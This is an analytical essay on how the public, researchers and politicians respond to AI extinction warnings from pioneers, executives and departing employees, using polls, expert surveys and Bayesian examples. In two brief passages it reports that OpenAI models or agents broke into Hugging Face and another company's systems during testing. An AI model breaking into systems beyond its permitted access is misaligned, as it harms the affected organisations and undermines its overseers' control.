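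In January 2023, before either pioneer spoke out, 55% of Americans in a Monmouth University poll were worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The pioneers could hardly have created that majority, but they may have made some of those people more certain or given them a respectable authority to cite.

Later polls asked different questions, so their results don't form a series. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, along with Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others. In July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with its claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The lower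 figure doesn't show that concern fell, because a person can want governments to guard against a danger that he thinks will probably never happen.

In the same poll, 85% of those who had used AI chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Presumably some respondents who said that AI might destroy humanity still use it, so such a belief may do little to change what people do.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, doubt that extinction warnings raised public interest. They note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letter, the statement and an international summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. In polls, the share of people concerned about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%. When they tested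 messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk performed worst, and those about jobs and children performed best.

They offer three reasons why extinction warnings might fail, none of which depends on the speaker:

- People avoid reminders of their own death, and may dismiss a message that forces one on them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so they find rapid progress towards superintelligence hard to believe.
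- People engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has experience of an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues have better evidence on mobilisation than on belief. A reader who has just seen Hinton's warning on a front page has little reason to search for it. Concern has been steady since 2023, but it could have jumped that spring, before many of the polls began. The researchers also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they count a warning that convinces people without moving them to act as a failure, though a scientist who only wants people to know about a danger might consider it a success.

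Events seem to have done more than speakers to revive the subject of AI risk in 2026. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, people who predicted catastrophe appeared to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Then OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and other developers reported similar incidents. Hinton and Bengio had been saying much the same thing throughout. Timing explains this revival better than the other explanations do, though the years of warnings may have prepared people to see a break-in as a step towards something worse.

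### Whether colleagues moved

AI researchers are a different audience because they knew Hinton and Bengio's work, could judge their arguments and had less need to rely on prizes. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the third survey took place in October 2023 and used nearly the same questions as the 2022 survey. The pioneers' turn therefore came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

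Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest results, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from a survey that researchers answered in December 2024. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last two columns of the table give researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

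| Survey | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely | Median chance of catastrophe | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% | – |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023 researchers brought their forecast forward by 12 years, but their median estimate of the danger did not change. They too had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and apparently drew the same conclusion about the speed of progress as Hinton and Bengio. If the pioneers had persuaded their colleagues about the danger, the median estimate should also have risen. This suggests that researchers were responding to the technology rather than to the warnings, at least in the first five months after the warnings.

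The median later rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. A median can jump when a few people change their answers, because most people choose round numbers. Suppose that 45 of 100 researchers say 10% and the other 55 say 5%. The median is 5%. If six of the 55 move to 10%, the median doubles, while the mean rises by 0.3 percentage points. The pioneers may have persuaded some of the researchers who raised their estimates, but some may have done so because AI models improved over those two years.

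The surveys are not perfectly comparable either. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew the 2023 sample from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, so the respondents changed as well as the opinions. Question wording also matters a great deal. In 2024, researchers asked when machines could automate every occupation gave a date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

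Only about one in ten of the 19,874 researchers invited in 2024 replied, and those who already worry may be more willing to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part in 2023 after reading the questions, because he thought they were written from a doomer's perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the surveys exaggerate how worried researchers are. This matters less for the trend, unless sceptics became more likely to refuse after 2023, when the subject had become a public quarrel. AI companies also publish less than they used to, so the surveys probably include too few of the people who build the most advanced systems, which would make researchers seem less worried than they are.

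Researchers who accept the danger don't agree on what to do. In 2024, 34% preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace. In another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, though a researcher who thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance can still worry more about deepfakes.

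Two newer surveys also found researchers divided, though neither has an earlier round for comparison. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of 103 AI researchers questioned in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that among 50 Nordic researchers and experts who answered the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, some thought the risk of an AI catastrophe was low, while three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%.

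The pioneers may have made their colleagues more willing to voice concerns they already held, an effect these surveys can't detect. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. Half the researchers in the 2022 survey had privately put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, when saying so in public could still make a scientist look foolish. If Hinton and Bengio made it respectable to voice these concerns, an anonymous survey would record no difference, but the public would suddenly hear from hundreds of worried experts.

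### Experiments on AI warnings

Experiments can separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of when they speak, but the closest ones on AI didn't test a convert. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a short text about AI and the environment. Some read that AI saves energy and others that it consumes as much as whole nations. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact on a scale from −100 to 100.

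| Text | Change from scientist | Change from journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text had a large effect, and the identity of the speaker hardly mattered. The speaker made a significant difference to only one outcome, the preference for a refrigerator with AI features, which could easily be chance given how many outcomes were tested. This counts against the idea that a scientist's job title makes a warning persuasive. It is weaker evidence about Hinton, whom many readers know by name. The journalist also reported scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific expertise to some extent.

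Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, gave 1,435 people articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. People accepted the message more when the article explained how scientists had reached their conclusions than when it relied mainly on trust in experts, although their support for policies did not differ reliably. By this reasoning, Hinton would do better to explain how copies of a model share what they learn than to mention his prize, especially if warning against his own field's interest brings him closer scrutiny.

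Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks, one of which appears to have been the New York Times report on Hinton's departure from Google. Afterwards the readers thought AI's effect on society was less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI safe, and the evidence for both changes was very strong. The study was inconclusive about whether the excerpts changed readers' views on humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to Hinton's warning.

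Hou and colleagues included these articles only to check that a single reading could change opinions, so they gave every reader in the group the same ones and did not vary the speaker. The readers could have responded to Hinton's change of mind, to his arguments or to the other two articles.

A talk at Harvard shows that a speaker can change an audience's views without having changed sides. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after Nate Soares spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. He is neither a deep-learning pioneer nor a convert from their side of the argument. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised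 counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

About 180 people attended and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because the answers came in broad bands, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject moved most, by an average of 12 points, while those who had heard a great deal moved by three.

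Experts who read Russell's arguments barely moved either, so familiarity with the subject may matter more than who is speaking. But the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at ten times the median for AI researchers. There was no control group, and some people may have felt that a higher answer was expected. Soares, who gave the talk, was also an author of the study. The result is fairly good evidence that a speaker needn't be a convert to persuade people, but it can't show whether Hinton would have moved the same audience further.

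There seems to be no published experiment that varies whether a speaker on AI is a convert. It would not be hard to run. Four groups could read the same warning from a scientist whom the introduction describes differently:

1. a computer scientist, with no further details
2. a Nobel laureate who has worried about AI for decades
3. a Nobel laureate who used to think the danger was remote
4. the same laureate, who also resigned from a technology company

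The difference between the first and second groups would measure the effect of prestige, between the second and third the effect of reversal, and between the third and fourth the effect of what the speaker appears to sacrifice. Repeating the experiment after a major incident would show how much the results depend on timing.

### How much two converts should count

How much the pioneers' turn should persuade people is a separate question from how much it does. As with the 100 insiders who might each warn about a safe product, the answer depends on how many experts could have turned. Suppose a field has 100 leading experts, and each has a 2% chance of turning against it even if the technology is safe, perhaps from regret, boredom or a wish for attention. An average of two would then turn against a safe technology, and the chance of at least two doing so is about 60%.

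Now suppose that each expert would have a 10% chance of turning if the technology were dangerous. The reader should expect ten converts, so two is a surprisingly low number. For a given number of converts, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.10 ÷ 0.02)^converts × (0.90 ÷ 0.98)^others

The table assumes a listener who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of danger. Each convert multiplies the odds of danger by 5, and each expert who doesn't convert multiplies them by about 0.92. One such expert barely lowers the odds, but 98 together lower them greatly.

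| Converts among 100 experts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 19% |
| 6 | 5.2 | 57% |
| 8 | 155 | 97% |

Real listeners should be less confident than the first and last rows suggest, because the figures are invented and the calculation treats the experts as independent. The result also depends on how readily experts convert when the danger is real. If only 3% would, two converts give a ratio of about 0.8, which is weak evidence either way. But the table shows why the number of experts who did not convert is as important as the number who did.

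The choice of group can reverse the conclusion. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared one Turing Award, and two of the three turned. With the same chances of 10% and 2%, the ratio is 5 × 5 × 0.92, or about 23, and the listener's estimate rises from 20% to 85%. The prize committee chose the three men years before any of them turned, which is a reason to take the small group seriously. On the other hand, people talk about this group partly because two of its members turned. If two other well-known researchers had turned instead, the newspapers would have grouped them under a different description.

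Hinton and Bengio also provide less evidence than two independent witnesses would. They had known each other for decades, and they changed their minds within months of each other after seeing the same systems. Suppose that once Hinton changes his mind, Bengio has a 60% chance of following if the technology is dangerous and a 30% chance if it is safe. Bengio's change of mind then multiplies the odds of danger by 2 instead of 5, and the listener's estimate rises to about 70%. If Bengio were equally likely to follow in either case, his change of mind would add no evidence, and the estimate would stay at about 53%.

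Surveys avoid part of this problem because they include people who never make the news. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, which is better evidence of what the profession thinks than the life stories of any two members. The researchers may still be mistaken in the same direction. Kestin and Soares note that people who think AI is very dangerous may be less likely to choose a career in it, which would make researchers' estimates too low. If so, converts are rarer within the field than they would be in a random group of equally clever people.

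Listeners should apply the same test to experts who become less worried. Such experts may be rare simply because few experts were worried in the first place. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts are unworried and 10 are worried, and that each has a 2% chance of switching sides for reasons unrelated to the facts. On average, 1.8 will become worried and 0.2 will stop worrying. The public would hear of nine converts to alarm for every one who went the other way, even though the danger had not changed. As more experts become worried, the numbers switching in each direction should become more equal, and a run of reassuring converts would then be no stronger as evidence than the earlier run of alarmed ones.

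At the Harvard event, for example, ten people in the audience described themselves as experts. Two lowered their estimate of the risk and the other eight did not change theirs. A reporter who interviewed only the two who lowered their estimates could write that the argument had failed with the people who knew most about it. But Kestin and Soares calculate that a result like this would happen fairly often if experts were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates.

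## How far this explains the response to executives and departing employees

Amodei and Altman run companies that sell AI, so people who hear them warn about it have to judge the speaker as well as the danger. Pollsters could find out directly what people conclude by asking whether the executives mean what they say. No published poll from September to December 2026 seems to have asked this, although at least six polling organisations questioned the public about AI that autumn.

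### What the pollsters asked

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question put to Americans on 13 November, comes closest in wording, but it is about the leaders of major AI companies and doesn't mention their warnings. Respondents could rate these leaders low because they think the leaders exaggerate the danger or hide it, or because they dislike billionaires.

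Quinnipiac University asked a similar question in September for its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", and 45% had none. Britons seem no warmer towards the companies. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five are not fans.

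A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, which ended on 20 September, covered the warnings more directly. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. While 55% thought slowing down was a good thing and 13% thought it was a bad thing, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The pollsters did not ask what people thought of the companies' reasons for proposing a slowdown and more oversight.

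Reporters have sometimes filled that gap themselves. The polling firm Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, about 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presents this as most Americans believing what AI leaders tell them, although Public Firstvasked about the risk and not about the leaders.

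People can fear AI without having listened to any executive. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, about its poll. He brought up the film *Terminator* and said his main worry was losing his job to trucks that drive themselves on the motorway day and night (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

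In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The two figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the public must both share the executives' stated fear and distrust the executives.

Trust is specific to a task, so people can take in a person's warning about a danger without trusting that person to manage it. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 American adults answer questions aloud into a microphone between 23 March and 3 April 2026. One question quoted Elon Musk's statements that AI is an existential risk and far more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. The firm reports that the warnings registered with many respondents,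 but that a majority did not trust him to manage the risk. A sizeable minority did, because of his intelligence and record.

When an executive calls his own product a threat to humanity, people who believe him learn something bad about what he is doing. Believing the warning can therefore lower their trust in him. Several of Slingshot's respondents pointed out, unprompted, that Musk warns about AI while building it.

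The accounts of surprising speakers mostly overlook whether the speaker helped cause the problem. In the experiments on reluctant testimony, the speaker usually describes a problem somebody else has caused, or gives up something he wanted. Bill Johnston, the student who recommended a rival for a scholarship, had done nothing wrong by applying for one. An executive's warning about AI is closer to a confession, and people can believe a confession without thinking better of the person who makes it.

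People seem to respond better to sacrifice than to words. Slingshot also told its respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Respondents from both parties praised Anthropic, and some took the blacklisting as proof that it had been right. This fits the idea that audiences credit speakers for what they give up. But most respondents already disliked the military uses, so they may just have approved of the refusal. Nobody asked whether the refusal made Anthropic's other claims more believable.

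The question also had to mention the loss. Most of Slingshot's respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. If an executive has lost something by giving a warning, people who have never heard of his company are unlikely to know about it.

### Whether the warnings turned people against AI

By the spring of 2026, some people in the industry and the government had begun to blame executives for AI's unpopularity. In a March NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, 26% viewed AI positively. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* quotes David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, as complaining that company heads were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Several of those company heads told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (2026) also blames the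 industry for its reputation.

Amodei denied in August 2026 that warnings such as his had turned the public against AI. He has an interest in denying it, since he gave many of those warnings. Sacks has an interest in the opposite view, because if fear of AI comes from careless talk by executives, the government's policy of rapid development doesn't need to change.

The case against the executives begins with what they said. Slingshot tested Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, which it attributed to an unnamed AI executive on the television programme *60 Minutes*. After hearing it, 48% of respondents expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Such statements probably frighten some people, but Slingshot had no comparison group that heard the same forecast from an economist or no forecast.

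LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a British poll by Opinium in September, in which almost one in four people said stark warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. Most of these had only cut down. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was about a third. If this is accurate, the warnings have changed behaviour and lost the industry some business, which would make them more like reluctant testimony than advertising. But people are poor judges of what caused their own behaviour, and they may accept a respectable reason for using AI less when a pollster suggests one. Records of how often they used AI before and after the warnings would be much better evidence.

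The longest comparable polling series only partly supports the executives' critics. Gallup and Bentley University regularly ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The table shows the percentage who answered "more harm than good", as reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
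| All adults | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Executives warned about AI throughout this period, but the share of all adults who saw more harm than good in it fell by nine points before rising by eight. If warnings steadily turned people against AI, that share should not have fallen. A defender of the theory could reply that the warnings changed from extinction in 2023 to unemployment in 2025, and that unemployment worries people more. The increase among young adults fits this reply, since the later warnings were about the jobs they were applying for. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%.

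It fits just as well with young people noticing for themselves that jobs were hard to get. In a survey described in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, nearly half expected AI to damage their careers, and they were also suspicious of the industry's leading figures. The trend in concern cannot show who or what caused it, because several possible causes were changing at once. Between 2025 and 2026 the companies released more capable models, built data centres that annoyed nearby residents, and talked about unemployment, and any of these could have caused the eight-point change.

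The size of the change also gives some reason for doubt. If 69% of the public heard the warnings, as in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and the warnings caused the whole eight-point rise, then about 12% of those who heard them must have changed their answer. The most surprising newspaper endorsements in Knight and Chiang's study moved about 3% of readers. People may have heard the executives dozens of times, so a larger effect is possible, but it would be unusually large for political persuasion.

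Quinnipiac's polls suggest that most of the rise in pessimism about AI came before the most prominent warnings. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. By the end of September, after weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with about 1,300 people in each poll, a difference of up to four points could easily be chance.

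Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. Most people were already distrustful before the warnings became frequent. In March, 76% thought companies were not open enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. A listener who already thinks companies conceal things may welcome a frank warning as an exception, or may wonder what else the company is leaving out.

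International comparisons don't settle the dispute either. Axios described fear of AI as largely American, citing a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, compared with 39% in the United States. On its own, that difference would be evidence against the American executives. But in Politico's six-country poll, the share of people who saw at least a moderate risk to humanity ranged from 55% to 65%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Besides the United States, the poll covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where people read about the same executives and use the same products.

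### The response to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He argued that companies were developing AI too fast for anyone to understand how it worked, and called for the race to slow down. Musk and Altman, who both compete with him, said they agreed.

Their support should count for more than the same words from Anthropic's friends. Altman had accused the company of fear-based marketing five months earlier, so readers would have expected him to criticize the essay. But a reader who suspects that all three want a pause in an expensive race will not be impressed that they agree.

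Politicians outside America treated the developers' alarm as evidence. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that if the people who develop the technology are clear about the danger, Europe should be too. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments not to ignore concerns raised by people at the front line of AI development. Both appealed to who was speaking, as we would expect if people earn trust by saying the opposite of what others expect from them.

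But they may also have chosen the most useful authority for something they already wanted to say. The response in Washington suggests that a surprising speaker doesn't change the mind of a politician with strong reasons to disagree. President Trump heard the same executives and called the fears a hoax. Politicians who accepted the warning drew incompatible policies from it. Bernie Sanders wanted a joint pause with China, while Steve Bannon wanted sanctions that would deprive China of American chips.

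Trump's voters were less certain than he was. In Politico's poll, 44% of people who had voted for him in 2024 favoured a pause in developing advanced models, and 40% favoured carrying on. The poll does not show whether the executives had persuaded any of them against Trump's advice. Public First began its interviews the day after the essay appeared and asked nobody beforehand, so support for a pause could have been just as high in August.

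A letter that employees published in July is harder to judge than an essay by one man, because its weight depends on how many colleagues could have signed and chose not to. Two hundred signatures would be remarkable from a staff of 400, but in a staff of 10,000 they might come only from people who were already worried when they were hired.

### When a warning becomes routine

Amodei has been giving warnings for years, and surprise fades with repetition. An example shows how repetition can also use up a warning's value as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an executive warns every year out of habit or that he examines new evidence each year and reports what he finds. In the second case, he warns in 80% of years if the danger is real and in 20% of years if it is not, and otherwise says that the latest evidence is reassuring. After *n* warnings in a row, the likelihood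 ratio is:

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2ⁿ)

The table gives the results for a listener who begins by thinking that there is a 20% chance of danger.

| The executive's record | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 warning | 1.5 | 27% |
| 4 warnings | 1.4 | 26% |
| 10 warnings | 1.1 | 22% |
| 3 warnings and 1 reassurance | 16 | 80% |

After ten warnings, the listener's belief in the danger is almost back to its starting level. Even if the danger were real, a man who examined the evidence each year would have a nearly 90% chance of finding something reassuring to report at least once in ten years, so an unbroken run of warnings mainly suggests that he warns out of habit. In this example, a single reassurance rules out the habit, and the three warnings then count in full.

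An executive who wants people to believe his warnings should therefore also say which models don't worry him. Anthropic does something like this when it sells most of its models and restricts one. But this helps only if he is as candid about his worries as he is about his reassurances. If he is reassuring about whatever he is selling and alarming about everything else, his reassurances are advertising and don't make his warnings more credible.

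This arithmetic applies to people who remember the record. Most of Slingshot's respondents could not tell the AI companies apart, so they are unlikely to have noticed that one chief executive warns more than the others. They may still hear Amodei as "the head of an AI company", and his warning will surprise them as long as they expect company heads to praise their products. That expectation is probably weakening too, because when the heads of three rival companies give the same warning within days, people will begin to expect it from the fourth.

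Researchers could easily check what people expect, as Wood did with Jim. A pollster could ask people each year how likely they think the head of an AI company is to call AI dangerous. If people already think it likely, surprise can no longer explain why they believe him.

Departing employees partly avoid the problem, because each resignation brings a new speaker about whom the public has no expectations. But anyone who has read about several such resignations knows roughly what the next employee will say. The companies also have enough employees that some would regularly resign with warnings even if the danger were small.

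### Two employees who left

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, left the company in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he understood that refusing would cost him shares he had already earned. The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. In May, Kelsey Piper of Vox published details of OpenAI's exit documents, and the company dropped the condition within days.

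Since OpenAI backed down, he may not have lost the money. That matters little to a listener judging his sincerity, which depends on the loss he expected when he decided. It may matter more to people who later hear only that an employee criticised his company and kept his shares.

Piper's reporting also let the public check what Kokotajlo had been willing to give up, whereas most people who resign on principle have to be taken at their word. The documents confirmed his account of the contracts, and his clearest effect was that OpenAI changed them. He also told the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, but no document could confirm that estimate and no company changed course because of it.

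*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, reached many readers outside the field, and Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. By then Kokotajlo's resignation was a year old, and the scenario was vivid and detailed enough to attract readers on its own. He also isn't a convert. He had been writing about dangerous AI before he joined OpenAI, so a sceptic can suspect him of knowledge bias. He now forecasts AI for a living, and alarming forecasts attract more notice than dull ones.

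Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that none of the companies was behaving responsibly and that they were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which was expensive because Anthropic went public that autumn. Outsiders could confirm that he had resigned and later look up the share price, but they could not calculate his sacrifice without knowing how many shares he had given up.

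Coxon insisted that his post was not a marketing stunt, but Interia reports that some commentators remained unconvinced. This seems the weakest of the possible suspicions about him. A man who has just forfeited his shares has no obvious reason to raise their price, and a company that wanted an advertisement would be unlikely to pay someone to call it reckless. Giving up the shares suggests that he meant what he said, but it doesn't rule out that he wanted fame, had a quarrel with his employer, or had spent so long among worried colleagues that he could no longer judge the danger well.

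His post includes a kind of reluctant testimony about the executives. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He was accusing their companies of gambling with human lives, so he had no reason to do them favours, and his statement is some evidence that executives don't privately dismiss their own warnings. But it also partly serves his interest, because his own alarm looks more reasonable if his former colleagues share it.

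Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, then supported the warning and put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years at more than 10%. Because Hubinger kept his job, listeners can't blame his statement on a grudge, as they might with Coxon. They can suspect that it suits his employer, though they can't reasonably suspect this of Coxon's warning. Together, the two men's statements rule out more explanations than either could alone. But the men worked at the same company, so they, like Hinton and Bengio, are not independent witnesses.

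The research on personal sacrifice suggests that people will trust someone like Coxon more than an executive, but some will examine his arguments less closely. Someone who admires Coxon for giving up a fortune could accept his date for the end of the world without asking how he arrived at it.

Reuters and Interia both mentioned his resignation when they reported the September polls, and Interia partly attributed the public mood to his post. The polls can't confirm this, because nobody asked people whether they had noticed his post or the other AI news of the time. Amodei's essay appeared within days of the resignation, Altman and Musk endorsed the essay almost at once, and the public was still hearing about the OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems that summer.

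### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment could give everyone the same warning and change only the description of the person who wrote it. The author would be an invented computer scientist with 30 years' experience, so that expertise stayed the same, and each participant would read one of five descriptions:

- a lifelong critic, who has always opposed the development of advanced AI
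- a neutral expert, who has no stake in the industry and has not taken a side before
- a convert, who used to tell the public that the danger was remote
- a serving executive, who runs a company that builds advanced AI
- a departing employee, who resigned from such a company and gave up his shares

Researchers would measure trust by asking about the author's honesty and competence separately, since an admission of error may raise one and lower the other. They would measure belief by asking participants for the probability of a catastrophe, and support for action by asking about a specific law and then offering to send a message to the participant's representative. To measure attention, they would use a separate group of people, who would see only the headline and description and choose whether to read on. If everyone could choose, each author would attract a different kind of reader, making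 the other comparisons unfair.

The four accounts predict different results.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Speaking against expectation earns trust | The convert, the executive and the departing employee all gain more trust and belief than the critic. |
| Converts persuade through their arguments | The convert gains belief without gaining trust, and loses this advantage if the arguments are weak. |
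| Reversal costs trust | People trust the convert less than the neutral expert. |
| Executives' warnings serve their own interests | The executive does worse than the departing employee, mainly among people who think that warnings help a company. |

To test the last prediction, researchers would have to ask participants whether the warning helped or hurt its author, rather than assume that an executive seems reluctant. They should also question everyone again after several weeks. If people trusted the departing employee because of his sacrifice, his advantage should shrink as they forget who wrote the warning. An advantage that came from closer attention to the arguments should last longer.

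Such an experiment would have to be large. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 = 1,568, or about 1,600 people in each group and 8,000 in all. On a question where opinion is evenly divided, 0.1 standard deviations is a difference of five percentage points, such as 55% against 50%. Detecting a difference of three points, roughly the effect of the most surprising newspaper endorsements, would take about 4,400 people in each group.

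Earlier experiments were much smaller. Lyons and colleagues had about 240 people for each video of Mark Lynas, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations. Wood had roughly 100 people in each group, enough to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. If surprising speakers have an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations, both studies would probably have missed it, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists.

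Two additions would require even more participants. If a quarter of participants did not answer the later questions, the researchers would have to start with more than 2,100 in each group. Testing whether a convert loses his advantage when his arguments are weak means comparing two differences. For an effect of 0.1, that takes about 3,100 people for each combination of author and argument, or more than 31,000 for all ten. Researchers could readily recruit enough people for the basic version, since Baxter-King and colleagues questioned nearly 15,000 in their first survey about vaccine endorsements.
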